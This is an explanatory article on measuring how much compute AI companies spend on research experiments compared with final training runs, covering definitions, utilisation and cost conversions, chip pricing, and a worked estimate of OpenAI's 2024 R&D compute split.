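# Measuring the compute AI companies spend on research experiments rather than final training runs

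## What counts as experiment compute

Experiment compute is the computing an AI company does on AI chips to test ideas for future models, rather than to train the model it releases or run that model for customers. People measure compute in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP), hours of chip time (GPU-hours, after the graphics processors often used), or dollars.

A language model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes a very large body of text. It first learns to predict the next fragment of text (pretraining), then to follow instructions and solve problems (post-training). People who quote the cost of training a model often mean only the final training run, which is the pretraining and post-training that directly produced the named model. Before that run begins, the company has already trained many other models, most of which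 the public never sees. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up roughly 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024.

The other 90% matters because it is an input to research. As Tadepalli (2026) describes it in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers supply the ideas and the code, R&D compute runs the tests, and neither is much use without enough of the other. An estimate of the returns to AI research that counts only the researchers therefore leaves out a necessary input. The total compute used to develop a model can also rise while the compute for its final run falls. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5 but probably took more compute to develop. Experiment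 spending also affects how easily competitors can catch up. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from publications, rumors or the leader's own model could match the result for a fraction of the price, though how large a fraction is unclear. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), two Chinese companies with far less compute than the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so the leaders' discoveries evidently don't remove the need for experiments of their own.

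### From an idea to a released model

Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model's architecture or training data will improve it. For example, Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of how the company built a small open model called SmolLM3, reports that adding a large archive of scientific papers doesn't produce stronger models and can make small ones worse, even though the papers look like ideal training text.

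In an ablation, researchers train a model with one ingredient removed or changed, keep everything else the same, and compare it with the unchanged version. Hugging Face ran its main ablations on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens (fragments of text). One such run used eight GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 300 GPU-hours, while the main SmolLM3 run used over 900 times as much. The team also ran ablations on the full 3-billion-parameter model, but with less than 1% of the final run's data. Full-size ablations are not an option when the final model is very large. The developers of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, ran some of their ablations on a 3-billion-parameter model instead. Each ablation uses little compute compared with the final run, but Hugging Face ran more than a hundred of them.

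A small test has an obvious weakness, which is that the result may not carry over to a big model. In Hugging Face's experience bad news carries over reliably (a change that hurts at small scale is safe to rule out) and good news less so. One remedy is a set of scaling-law runs: the team trains models of several sizes, fits a curve that relates size and data to performance, and extends the curve to the size it actually wants. The Allen Institute for AI did this for its OLMo models, and Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, note that developers then throw the smaller models away. They also give a formula, from earlier work by Schwartz and colleagues, for what a machine-learning result costs:

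Cost ∝ E × D × H

Here E is the cost of processing one training example, D is the number of examples, and H is the number of experiments. Developers commonly report E × D, the price of one pass through training, and leave out H. (The formula is crude, since an ablation costs far less than a final run. But H is where the missing compute sits.)

Derisking runs come next. These are trial runs closer to full size. According to Timewell, a Japanese website that summarized OpenAI's account of building GPT-4.5, OpenAI began several large derisking runs a year before the final run. It started from GPT-4's configuration, which it already trusted, and added new elements one at a time to check that each still helped as the scale grew.

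*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which breaks down the compute behind a speech model called Moshi, attributes almost 14% of the total to debugging and failed runs. The study counts a run as failed if it performed too badly to help the researchers choose settings. Large runs can also go wrong, and Hugging Face had to restart the main SmolLM3 run after a trillion tokens.

Meanwhile, the company may use an existing model to write training examples for the new one, which is called synthetic data generation. It runs evaluations, or standardized tests, on nearly everything it trains. It fully trains some models but decides not to release them. Eventually it releases a model after a final training run, and from then on chips are used to answer customers' requests. Running a trained model is called inference, whether the request comes from a customer or an employee.

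### Four quantities, each inside the last

Total compute is all the chip time a company uses or reserves, whether or not it owns the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts what each developer uses, because some developers rent most of their chips from other companies. R&D compute is total compute minus the compute that serves customers, and it includes final training runs. Non-final R&D compute excludes those runs. Experiment compute is the part of non-final R&D compute that tests ideas.

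- R&D compute = total compute − serving customers
- Non-final R&D compute = R&D compute − final training runs
- Experiment compute = non-final R&D compute − synthetic data, unreleased models and other work that tests nothing

For the totals to add up, compute used by the automatic filters that check customer traffic for misuse counts as serving customers, and an idle chip's time counts toward whichever activity reserved it.

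Outsiders can almost never separate experiments from the rest of a company's non-final R&D compute. They may know the company's total R&D compute spending and which models it released, so they estimate the cost of the final runs and subtract it. The remainder is all non-final R&D compute, though it is commonly called "experiments". For MiniMax and Zhipu AI, Denain and Wu had R&D totals from stock-market documents and their own estimates of the final runs, but no breakdown of the rest. A company's own labels may not help either. Epoch AI had separate reported figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending on "training" and "research", but it couldn't tell how OpenAI distinguished the two, so it added them together. A published figure for experiments is therefore usually an upper bound on experiment compute in the strict sense, provided that the estimate of the final runs is about right.

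An invented company with 100 units of total compute makes the differences concrete.

| Use of compute | Units | Narrowest quantity it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Small tests and ablations | 12 | Experiment compute |
| Scaling-law runs | 5 | Experiment compute |
| Derisking runs | 7 | Experiment compute |
| Failed test runs | 3 | Experiment compute |
| Evaluation of test runs | 3 | Experiment compute |
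| Synthetic data generation | 5 | Non-final R&D compute |
| A finished model that the company shelved | 6 | Non-final R&D compute |
| Abandoned first attempt at the final run | 2 | Non-final R&D compute |
| Inference by AI agents doing research | 3 | Non-final R&D compute |
| Evaluation of the finished model before release | 1 | Non-final R&D compute |
| Final training run | 8 | R&D compute |
| Serving customers | 45 | Total compute |

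The first five rows add up to 30 units of experiment compute. Adding the next five gives 47 units of non-final R&D compute. The final run brings R&D compute to 55, and serving customers brings the total to 100. The final-run share, meaning final training runs divided by R&D compute, is 8/55, or about 15%.

The claim that "most compute goes to experiments" is true of R&D compute, where experiments use 30 of 55 units (55%), but false of total compute, where they use 30 of 100 (30%). An outsider who can see only the 47 units of R&D compute not used for final training runs, and counts them all as experiments, would put the share at 85% of R&D compute and 47% of the total. These percentages range from 30% to 85%, though all are calculated correctly.

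The more of its compute a company uses to serve customers, the more a percentage of R&D compute differs from a percentage of total compute. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of it went to serving customers. The two percentages would therefore differ less for Anthropic than for the invented company, which uses 45% of its compute to serve customers.

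Compute budgets can also be divided by the aim of the work. In November 2026 several researchers took this approach when they proposed limits on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, separate "capabilities" R&D, which includes both experiments and the training of more capable models, from the rest of the budget. An ablation for a safety project could be experiment compute in the sense used here but fall outside their capabilities category. Westover and Sheffield (2026) drew up a detailed classification in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, but concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect one.

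### Hard cases

The definitions above are also fuzzy at the edges, and some of the edges are big.

The company trained the shelved model at full scale and meant to sell it, but never released it, so its 6 units are non-final under the definitions. If the company later releases the model, the final-run share rises from 15% to 25%, even though the compute used for training hasn't changed. Classification affects real accounts in a similar way. The list of final training runs in Morrison and colleagues includes six OLMo models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. They used about 84 of the 913 megawatt-hours of electricity on that list. With those six counted as final training, as in the paper, development used about 50% as much electricity as final training. Counting them as development raises the figure to about 66%.

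GPT-4.5 may have come close to being a much larger example. Epoch AI thinks it was probably an attempt at the model OpenAI wanted to call GPT-5. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 instead, so its training run counts as final. If OpenAI had dropped the model, the run's whole cost would have counted as non-final R&D compute. The run still wouldn't have been an experiment by the definition used here, because it was meant to produce a product. But a company surely learns something from a failed product, and outsiders can't easily check what a run was for.

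Reusing a base model can also lead to counting the same run twice. Suppose 6 of the 8 units in the final run went to pretraining a base model, and the company spent 1 unit turning it into a chatbot and 1 unit turning it into a coding assistant. Each product took 7 units to train, but adding the two gives 14 units when the company used only 8. Denain and Wu therefore count a shared base only once. The extra training for each product can be hard to estimate. For OpenAI's o-series, a line of reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the base models.

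The earlier model can also serve as a teacher in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* identifies three separate uses of compute (training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the training material) and observes that policies typically count only the first. This is less of a problem for a company-wide budget, because if one company did all three, its R&D compute includes them all. The student's training is a final run, the teacher's output is data generation, and the teacher's own training is a final run only if the company released the teacher. It is unclear where to count the teacher's compute only when estimating the compute used for the student alone.

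Training can also continue after a model's release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well, and a company can keep doing this to a model that customers already use. The consistent rule is to count this training as final if it leads to an update that the company ships, and as non-final otherwise. The rule is hard to apply from outside the company. For the later versions and offshoots of GPT-4o, Epoch AI's range for the added compute ran from 1% to 100% of the original model's.

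Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to separate from inference, because the model's attempts at the tasks are themselves inference. Dean and Larsen count these attempts as a company's internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. If the run produced a released model, the attempts belong in the final training run, so a log that sorts jobs by type rather than purpose could understate the compute used for final runs. Companies may also train on their customers' conversations. In an illustrative budget, Dean and Larsen assign 2% of all compute to customer inference that feeds back into training and 19% to customer inference that doesn't. It seems simplest to count that 2% as serving customers, who would have got their answers anyway, and to count only the later training as R&D.

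AI agents that do research are the hardest case to classify, and the one growing fastest in importance. An agent reads results, writes code and starts training runs, and all of its thinking is inference on the company's chips. The runs it starts are plainly experiments. Its thinking looks more like labor, since it replaces the work of a human researcher, whose thinking nobody counts as compute. The amounts are no longer small. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work, and about 30,000 agents were active at once on its most-used internal platform, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's published figures.

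In the invented budget, the agents' 3 units count as R&D compute, because the agents help develop models, but not as experiment compute, because the agents use those units to think about tests rather than run them. Counting them as experiments would raise experiment compute from 30 units to 33. If a researcher models AI progress with labor and compute as separate inputs and treats the agents as extra labor, their 3 units must be subtracted from compute to avoid counting them twice. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log which agent started each R&D job on their chips, which would make that separation possible in practice.

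## Converting between dollars, chip-hours and operations

Company accounts record compute in dollars, while researchers usually give the size of a training run in FLOP. Anyone who wants to subtract one from the other has to convert, and most published estimates use some version of this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The part in parentheses is the number of useful operations one chip completes in an hour. Dividing the run's FLOP by that number gives GPU-hours, and multiplying GPU-hours by the hourly price per GPU gives dollars.

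The FLOP figure for a language model often comes from a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a small part of the network, so only the parameters the token passes through (the active parameters) count.

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second for Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak as the H100. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the work achieves. Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) puts it at 35% to 45% for well-optimized models, while Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. Epoch AI used about $2 an hour as the general price of an H100 in 2024, within a range of $1.50 to $3.

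Suppose a run takes 10^26 FLOP on chips with that peak, at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Each chip completes about 8.9 × 10^17 useful operations an hour, so the run takes about 112 million GPU-hours and costs $225 million. If utilisation could be between 15% and 35% and the price between $1.50 and $3, the cost could range from $120 million to $560 million, even though the FLOP count and the chip are known exactly.

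Now lower utilisation to 5% and leave everything else alone. The run takes 562 million GPU-hours and costs $1.12 billion, five times as much.

A figure of 5% is plausible for reinforcement learning, and it is compatible with both ranges that Denain and Wu assume (5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix). The figure is low because the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them. *RollPacker* (2025) found that writing took about 70% of each training step in tests on a 14-billion-parameter model with 32 GPUs. Chips that write text spend much of their time fetching data from memory rather than calculating. The answers also differ in length, so some chips finish early and sit idle until the longest answer is complete.

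Published utilisation figures for reinforcement learning can be much too high for this purpose. veRL, a common training program, reports utilisation only for the updates to the model, and *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that a FLOP total based on that figure leaves out the compute used to generate text. *ThunderSync* (2026) counts the time spent generating text but leaves out the chips that do it. The formula needs utilisation across all the chips and all the hours that the company paid for.

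### From a utilisation figure to a bill

The same problem affects pretraining, though less severely. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to check the formula against a real run. The company pretrained a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the reported utilisation of 21%, on chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the run should have taken about 2.0 million GPU-hours. It actually occupied 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours.

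Utilisation was 21% when the run was going well. But the run crashed and restarted about a hundred times, and after each restart it typically needed 50 minutes to return to 95% of full speed. Averaged over every step, utilisation was 18%. Only 77% of the elapsed time went to steps that contributed to the finished model. The rest went to detecting crashes, restarting, and redoing work lost since the last save, plus 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14%, close to the 13% obtained by dividing the run's FLOP by the maximum the chips could have performed in 21.9 days. An outsider who used the 21% would have underestimated the GPU-hours by almost 40%. Reflection AI's experience doesn't look unusual, since Uptime Institute estimates that GPU servers used for training run only about 80% of the time.

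The total also depends on whether it includes capacity that a company reserves but doesn't use for the run. Reflection AI used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares that ran low-priority jobs in the meantime. Counting the spares would raise the total from 3.2 to about 3.6 million GPU-hours.

A utilisation figure is also meaningless without the peak it refers to. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and switching from the usual 16-bit format to the 8-bit format FP8 doubles the theoretical peak. Ceramic, an AI company, gives 40% as typical utilisation but 20% for mixture-of-experts models trained in FP8. Both figures imply the same actual speed, because 20% of the FP8 peak equals 40% of the 16-bit peak. Combining the 20% figure with the 16-bit peak would overestimate the cost by a factor of two.

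This mistake is easy to make. In *SAKURAONE*, Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026) ran a standard training benchmark on H100s at 757 trillion operations per second per chip. They reported 38% utilisation because they divided by a peak of 1,979 trillion. Dividing by the 989 trillion in the example above would give 77%. Denain and Wu use yet another peak, 1,513 trillion, for the one model in their sample trained in FP8. Utilisation figures can also be low for reasons other than low precision. Reflection AI trained mostly in 16-bit and divided by the 16-bit peak, and still got only 21%.

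### Why experiments use chips less fully

Denain and Wu expect research to have lower utilisation than final runs, because researchers wait between runs, debug their code, and lose jobs to failures. Companies have a strong incentive to keep the chips busy throughout a final training run. The Information describes training work as "bursty", with chip use jumping, then dropping while researchers study the results and decide what to try next. Queues can waste time too, since a job that needs many chips at once can't start until enough are free.

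NVIDIA, which runs its own research clusters, distinguishes several ways to lose GPU time. A working chip may have no job, or its job may leave it idle or use it inefficiently. NVIDIA rates inefficient use as the most frequent of these problems and chips without a job as the least frequent. When a job leaves a chip idle, other jobs often can't use it, because many clusters give each job exclusive use of its GPUs until its reservation ends. On the research cluster studied in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), half of the jobs used less than 5% of their GPUs' processing units on average.

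GPU capacity can go unused because nobody reserves it or because reserved GPUs sit idle. On a small cluster at Boston University (2026), researchers reserved 60% of the GPU capacity between July and September 2026 and used 54% of the GPU-hours they had reserved, so only about a third of the capacity was in use. A scheduler's records alone would not show the idle time on reserved GPUs. The University of Chicago cautions that its records show when a job held a GPU, but not whether the GPU was busy.

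None of these university figures is MFU, and they are probably higher than MFU would be. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that a chip waiting on its memory can still count as busy, so "GPU utilisation" may stay high while MFU drops.

Small jobs score low on this looser measure. Konishi and colleagues logged an 800-GPU cluster while a single project used it to adapt existing language models to medical work. Median GPU utilisation was 98% for jobs on 17 to 32 machines with eight GPUs each, but only 23% for jobs on one machine and 18% for jobs on two. The small jobs included tasks like preparing data and evaluating models, which depend more on CPUs and storage.

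But jobs on four machines or fewer took less than 5% of the GPU time, though they made up 86% of all jobs. Failed jobs took 0.3%. The much higher figure for Moshi also covers debugging and runs that performed badly. Jobs that researchers cancelled took 73.5% of the GPU time on the medical project, but much of that wasn't waste, since people commonly set a run's maximum length too high and stop it once the model has learned enough or clearly won't. So small jobs and crashes could have lowered average utilisation only slightly on this cluster. This may well not hold for a frontier company with thousands of experiments in progress.

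Small training runs aren't necessarily inefficient while running. Hugging Face's 300-GPU-hour ablations had a respectable utilisation of about 25%, assuming its chips had an H100's peak speed. More of the inefficiency may therefore occur between experiments or in jobs that aren't training.

The only MFU figure for a whole AI company is for xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and an MFU of about 11%, according to an internal memo that a source described to The Information. A researcher at a rival called that "appallingly low", but added that most of xAI's competitors find it difficult to get above 40%. At 11%, the 10^26 FLOP run in the example would cost $511 million. The memo's figure may partly reflect problems particular to xAI, and it doesn't separate experiments from final runs. The other measurements don't compare the two inside a frontier company either, so any figure for the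 difference in MFU between them is an assumption.

### Shares of money and shares of operations

If utilisation differs between activities, an activity's share of spending can differ from its share of operations. Suppose final runs take 10% of a company's R&D compute spending and run at 30% utilisation, while everything else runs at 15%. The ratio of operations in final runs to operations in everything else is then 10 × 0.30 to 90 × 0.15, or 3 to 13.5, so final runs account for about 18% of all operations (3/16.5).

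In general, if final runs take a share s of the spending, with utilisation u for final runs and v for everything else:

Share of operations = s × u ÷ (s × u + (1 − s) × v)

This assumes the same price and the same kind of chip for both. With s fixed at 10%, the result depends only on the ratio of u to v:

| Utilisation of final runs | Utilisation of everything else | Final runs' share of operations |
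|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 30% | 15% | 18% |
| 30% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 15% | 7% |

Denain and Wu note that their figures are shares of spending, and that research may involve fewer operations per dollar than final training. In the third row, this difference lowers the share of R&D compute that is not final training from 90% to 60%.

The last row shows the opposite case, where the final run uses chips less fully than the experiments do. This can happen because post-training now includes a lot of reinforcement learning. Reflection AI pretrained its model on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks. If it used all of them throughout, reinforcement learning took 7.1 million GPU-hours, against 3.2 million for pretraining. At any given time, roughly 80% to 84% of those chips were generating answers rather than updating the model.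 At 5% utilisation, reinforcement learning would have used about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, fewer than pretraining used in less than half the GPU-hours. An estimate that assumes ordinary pretraining utilisation for a run like this will greatly understate the cost of the final run and overstate the remainder, which people attribute to experiments.

### Rented chips, owned chips and changing prices

The price per GPU-hour is harder to estimate than it was in 2024, when most people in the market expected H100 rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, the 10^26 FLOP run costs $191 million and $264 million, respectively.

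Prices have stayed volatile since. In early September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up from $2.69 a month before, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The newer B200 rented for $6.75 an hour. Between May and November the price of renting a B200 without a long contract rose 28%, but the price of a 24-month contract rose only 14%, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that by the end of November some sellers had unsold servers and rents were falling again.

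None of these is necessarily what an AI company pays. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a comparison by a firm that rents out GPUs, found posted prices of $2.20 to $12.29 an hour for the same chip in July. Most rentals by value happen under privately negotiated contracts, and SemiAnalysis reports that AI labs dominate the deals that last four or five years. In 2026, a lab may therefore be paying a price it agreed to in 2024.

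A company that owns its chips pays no rent for them, and its accounts spread the purchase price over the years it expects to use them (depreciation). Spheron found single H100 cards at $25,000 to $35,000. A $30,000 card costs $0.57 an hour spread over six years, or $1.14 over three, excluding the server, the building and the electricity. This is a fraction of the rent for the same hour of use. Depreciation is the right choice for matching a company's own accounts. For comparing an owner with a renter, it is better to price both at the rental rate, because an owner who runs experiments gives up the chance to rent those chips out.

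A series that covers several years also mixes generations of chips. At peak, one hour on Reflection AI's chips is worth 2.3 hours on an H100, so its 3.2 million GPU-hours of pretraining correspond to about 7.3 million H100-hours. Adding up raw GPU-hours across generations would therefore understate a company's growth. Applying a single figure for operations per dollar to old and new budgets would also mislead, because chips, rents and utilisation all change. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) gives a long, inflation-adjusted series, but it uses purchase prices without running costs, and peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower than the formats AI companies mostly train in. The series is useful for the long-term trend in hardware, but its figures can't go straight into the formula.

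### Which unit to use

Dollars work well for questions about budgets, such as what share of revenue a company spends on research. Outsiders also get compute totals in dollars more often than in chip-hours or operations.

Chip-hours are better for questions about allocation. A company with a fixed number of chips has to decide each week who gets them, and chips reserved for a debugging session are unavailable for a training run, regardless of their rental price or how few operations the session performs. Chip-hours can also be the quantity that outsiders have the best evidence for. Epoch AI knew more about the cluster and duration for GPT-4.5 than about the FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying chips, hours and price per chip-hour, which didn't require a utilisation figure.

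The number of operations available determines what an experiment can test. Testing whether an idea still works on a model ten times as large, with ten times as much data, takes about a hundred times as many operations. Higher spending doesn't guarantee more operations. A company that renewed its H100 contracts at the going rate in March 2026 paid 38% more per hour than it would have paid the previous October for the same chips.

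## OpenAI in 2024: subtracting final training runs from the research bill

In 2025, Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of how an AI company divides its R&D compute, covering OpenAI's spending in 2024. The subtraction method is convenient to apply to OpenAI because the company rented nearly all its AI chips from cloud companies that year. Its cloud bills therefore cover essentially all the compute it used, and they are already in dollars.

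### The bill

Journalists saw financial documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. Epoch AI took three figures for 2024 from reports in The Information and the New York Times: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years".

To amortise a cost is to spread it over several years of accounts. If a company spends a sum in one year and spreads it evenly, each year's accounts show only a fraction of it, so

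Amount spent = yearly charge × number of years

Epoch AI assumed two years, which turns the $1 billion charge into $2 billion of spending. It chose two for simplicity and concedes that the meaning of the line isn't entirely clear. (Companies usually amortise chips they have bought, and OpenAI was renting.)

The doubling also assumes that the whole charge came from money spent in 2024. On a two-year schedule, half the cost of any research compute bought in 2023 would also be charged in 2024. If OpenAI had spent $500 million in 2023, $250 million of the 2024 charge would come from that earlier spending, and research spending in 2024 would be $1.5 billion rather than $2 billion.

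Epoch AI combined spending on "training" and "research" because the boundary between them is unknown, giving a total of $5 billion for R&D compute. Inference brings total compute spending to $6.8 billion. That figure excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, but the exclusion affects only the inference portion.

The leaked figures are at least consistent with each other. *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion, and expected revenue was about $3.7 billion, which implies costs of about $8.7 billion. *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024), as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, reported that training and running models would take 60% to 80% of spending each year. The three compute figures total $5.8 billion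 before any adjustment for amortisation, which is within the $5.2 billion to $7.0 billion that this share would imply for 2024.

The documents date from September, so all figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI, whose *AI companies* database supplied the totals, warns against treating any single entry as completely reliable.

### Pricing the final runs

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the spending on final training runs. Epoch AI assumed that it was trained at Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, and estimated the cluster's size from satellite images and a third party's figure. The run probably lasted from May to September 2024. The low and high values below are 10th and 90th percentiles, so Epoch AI gives the true value an 80% chance of falling between them.

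| Quantity | Low | High | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,200 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of low times high. It suits quantities that could be wrong by some factor in either direction. Multiplying the three midpoints, with 24 hours in a day, gives

63,200 × 122 × 24 × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

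for about 185 million GPU-hours. Ordinary averages of the same ranges would give about $480 million, so even the choice of midpoint matters somewhat. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million and the three high values $1.19 billion. But the three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. If they vary independently, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 10th and 90th percentiles for the cost are roughly $205 million and $750 million.

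Epoch AI has also used other figures for GPT-4.5. In its article on GPT-5, it illustrated an argument with a pretraining cost of about $200 million for GPT-4.5, but in a note to the same passage it said it expected the cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million cost of xAI's Grok 4. The estimate in the note is closer to the $390 million figure.

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated FLOP and applied the cost formula with standard assumptions about utilisation and price. The costs below use 25% utilisation and $2.12 an hour, and assume that each of the last two ranges covers its whole group of models.

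| Model | Range of training compute | Geometric midpoint | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP | $53 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $8 million |
| Sora Turbo (video) | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $24 million |
| o-series | 1% to 30% of its base models | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | $3 million |
| Updates of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $5 million |

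These costs add up to $93 million. The o-series figure is probably too low, since reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, but at 5% utilisation it would rise only to $17 million. Sora Turbo could change the total more, because its range spans a factor of 100, and at the top of that range it would cost $238 million.

The final runs total about $486 million, or 9.7% of $5 billion. According to the website Aigazine, Epoch AI's own chart shows $400 million for GPT-4.5 and $80 million for the rest, which gives the 9.6% that Denain and Wu quote. Either way, about $4.5 billion is left over.

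### Which releases to count

A company pays for a training run months before it releases the model. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, for example, in mid-2024 and released it in February 2025. If Epoch AI had counted only models released in 2024, it would have left out the largest run OpenAI paid for that year. It therefore counted models released from the end of the first quarter of 2024 to the end of the first quarter of 2025.

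Epoch AI acknowledges that this rule is rough. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so OpenAI may have paid for some of its training in 2023. But removing GPT-4o altogether would lower the share by only about one percentage point.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Final training runs would have had to cost $2.5 billion, about five times the central estimate, to make up half of a $5 billion research bill. Each row below changes one assumption, except the last, which moves every cost range to its upper end.

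| Change | Final runs | R&D compute | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $486 million | $5.0 billion | 10% |
| Research compute taken as reported, without doubling | $486 million | $4.0 billion | 12% |
| Research compute amortised over four years | $486 million | $7.0 billion | 7% |
| Only models released in calendar 2024 | $93 million | $5.0 billion | 2% |
| One more run at GPT-4.5's price | $878 million | $5.0 billion | 18% |
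| All three GPT-4.5 ranges at the upper end | $1.28 billion | $5.0 billion | 26% |
| Every cost range at the upper end | $1.96 billion | $5.0 billion | 39% |

None of these assumptions changes the conclusion that final training runs were a minority of the spending. The amortisation assumption looks like the weakest step but barely affects the result. The choice of release window has a larger effect, but changing it mainly lowers the share. Extending the window by two quarters, however, would add GPT-5, released in August 2025. If GPT-5 cost as much as GPT-4.5, the share would be 18%, though most of that money was presumably spent in 2025 and doesn't belong in the 2024 bill.

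Large unreleased models count as non-final R&D compute by definition, so they can't overturn the result by themselves. One could reasonably count every full-scale run instead, released or not, but those runs would make up half the total only if OpenAI had trained and shelved about five models as expensive as GPT-4.5 in a single year. Models that OpenAI sold to particular customers without a public release are another gap, but Denain and Wu expect it to be small because such models were probably light modifications of public ones.

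Final training runs make up more than half of the research bill only under a combination of unlikely assumptions. With every cost range at its upper end and no doubling of research compute, their share is 49%. Also lowering utilisation for the smaller models to 15% raises it to 62%. If the three GPT-4.5 ranges are independent, the chance that all three true values exceed their upper ends is one in a thousand, and this scenario requires other errors as well.

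So "a minority" looks safe. "About 10%" is much less so, and I'd-be-unsurprised values run from roughly 5% to 20%.

 

The remaining $4.5 billion is less sensitive than the percentage to errors in the estimated cost of the final runs. If those runs had cost twice the central estimate, their share would double to 19%, but the remainder would fall by only 11%, to about $4.0 billion. An error in the research bill would affect the remainder, as a measure of research input, far more than the same percentage error in the cost of GPT-4.5.

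### A conflicting figure for inference

Some later evidence conflicts with this bill. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, the independent journalist Ed Zitron published figures from documents about OpenAI's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They show that OpenAI spent $3.77 billion on inference in 2024, over twice the $1.8 billion that Epoch AI used. A bad projection for the last quarter can't explain the gap, because inference spending on Azure had already reached $2.3 billion by the end of September. Zitron could not reconcile the two figures.

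One possible explanation is that the documents define inference differently. Azure's figure may include any running of a trained model, while OpenAI may have counted the inference it used for synthetic data and evaluations as research. OpenAI's audited accounts give this some support. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that the company's cost of revenue (what it spends to deliver its products) was $2.65 billion in 2024. If the Azure figure is right, OpenAI must have recorded at least $1.1 billion of inference outside cost of revenue.

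The final-run share depends on what the extra inference spending was for. If it was for research, R&D compute could still be $5 billion. If it all served customers and the $6.8 billion total is right, only $3.0 billion remains for R&D, and the final-run share rises to 16%.

The audited accounts also limit how large the bill can be. OpenAI's R&D expense for 2024 was $7.81 billion, including salaries and stock awards. Epoch AI's $5 billion leaves $2.8 billion for those and everything else. A four-year amortisation schedule would leave only $0.8 billion. That is hard to believe, because the 2024 investor documents projected $700 million in personnel costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, and stock awards were a large additional expense. This assumes that the audited figure doesn't itself spread research costs over several years. 2024 revenue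 in the same accounts was $3.7 billion, as the documents had projected.

### What the remainder contains

The $4.5 billion estimate in Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* covers very different kinds of work. It counts speculative tests of new architectures together with work to make existing products cheaper, so it doesn't measure how much OpenAI spends on basic research. It also includes full training runs for models that OpenAI hadn't released by March 2025, whether it had abandoned them or was about to launch them.

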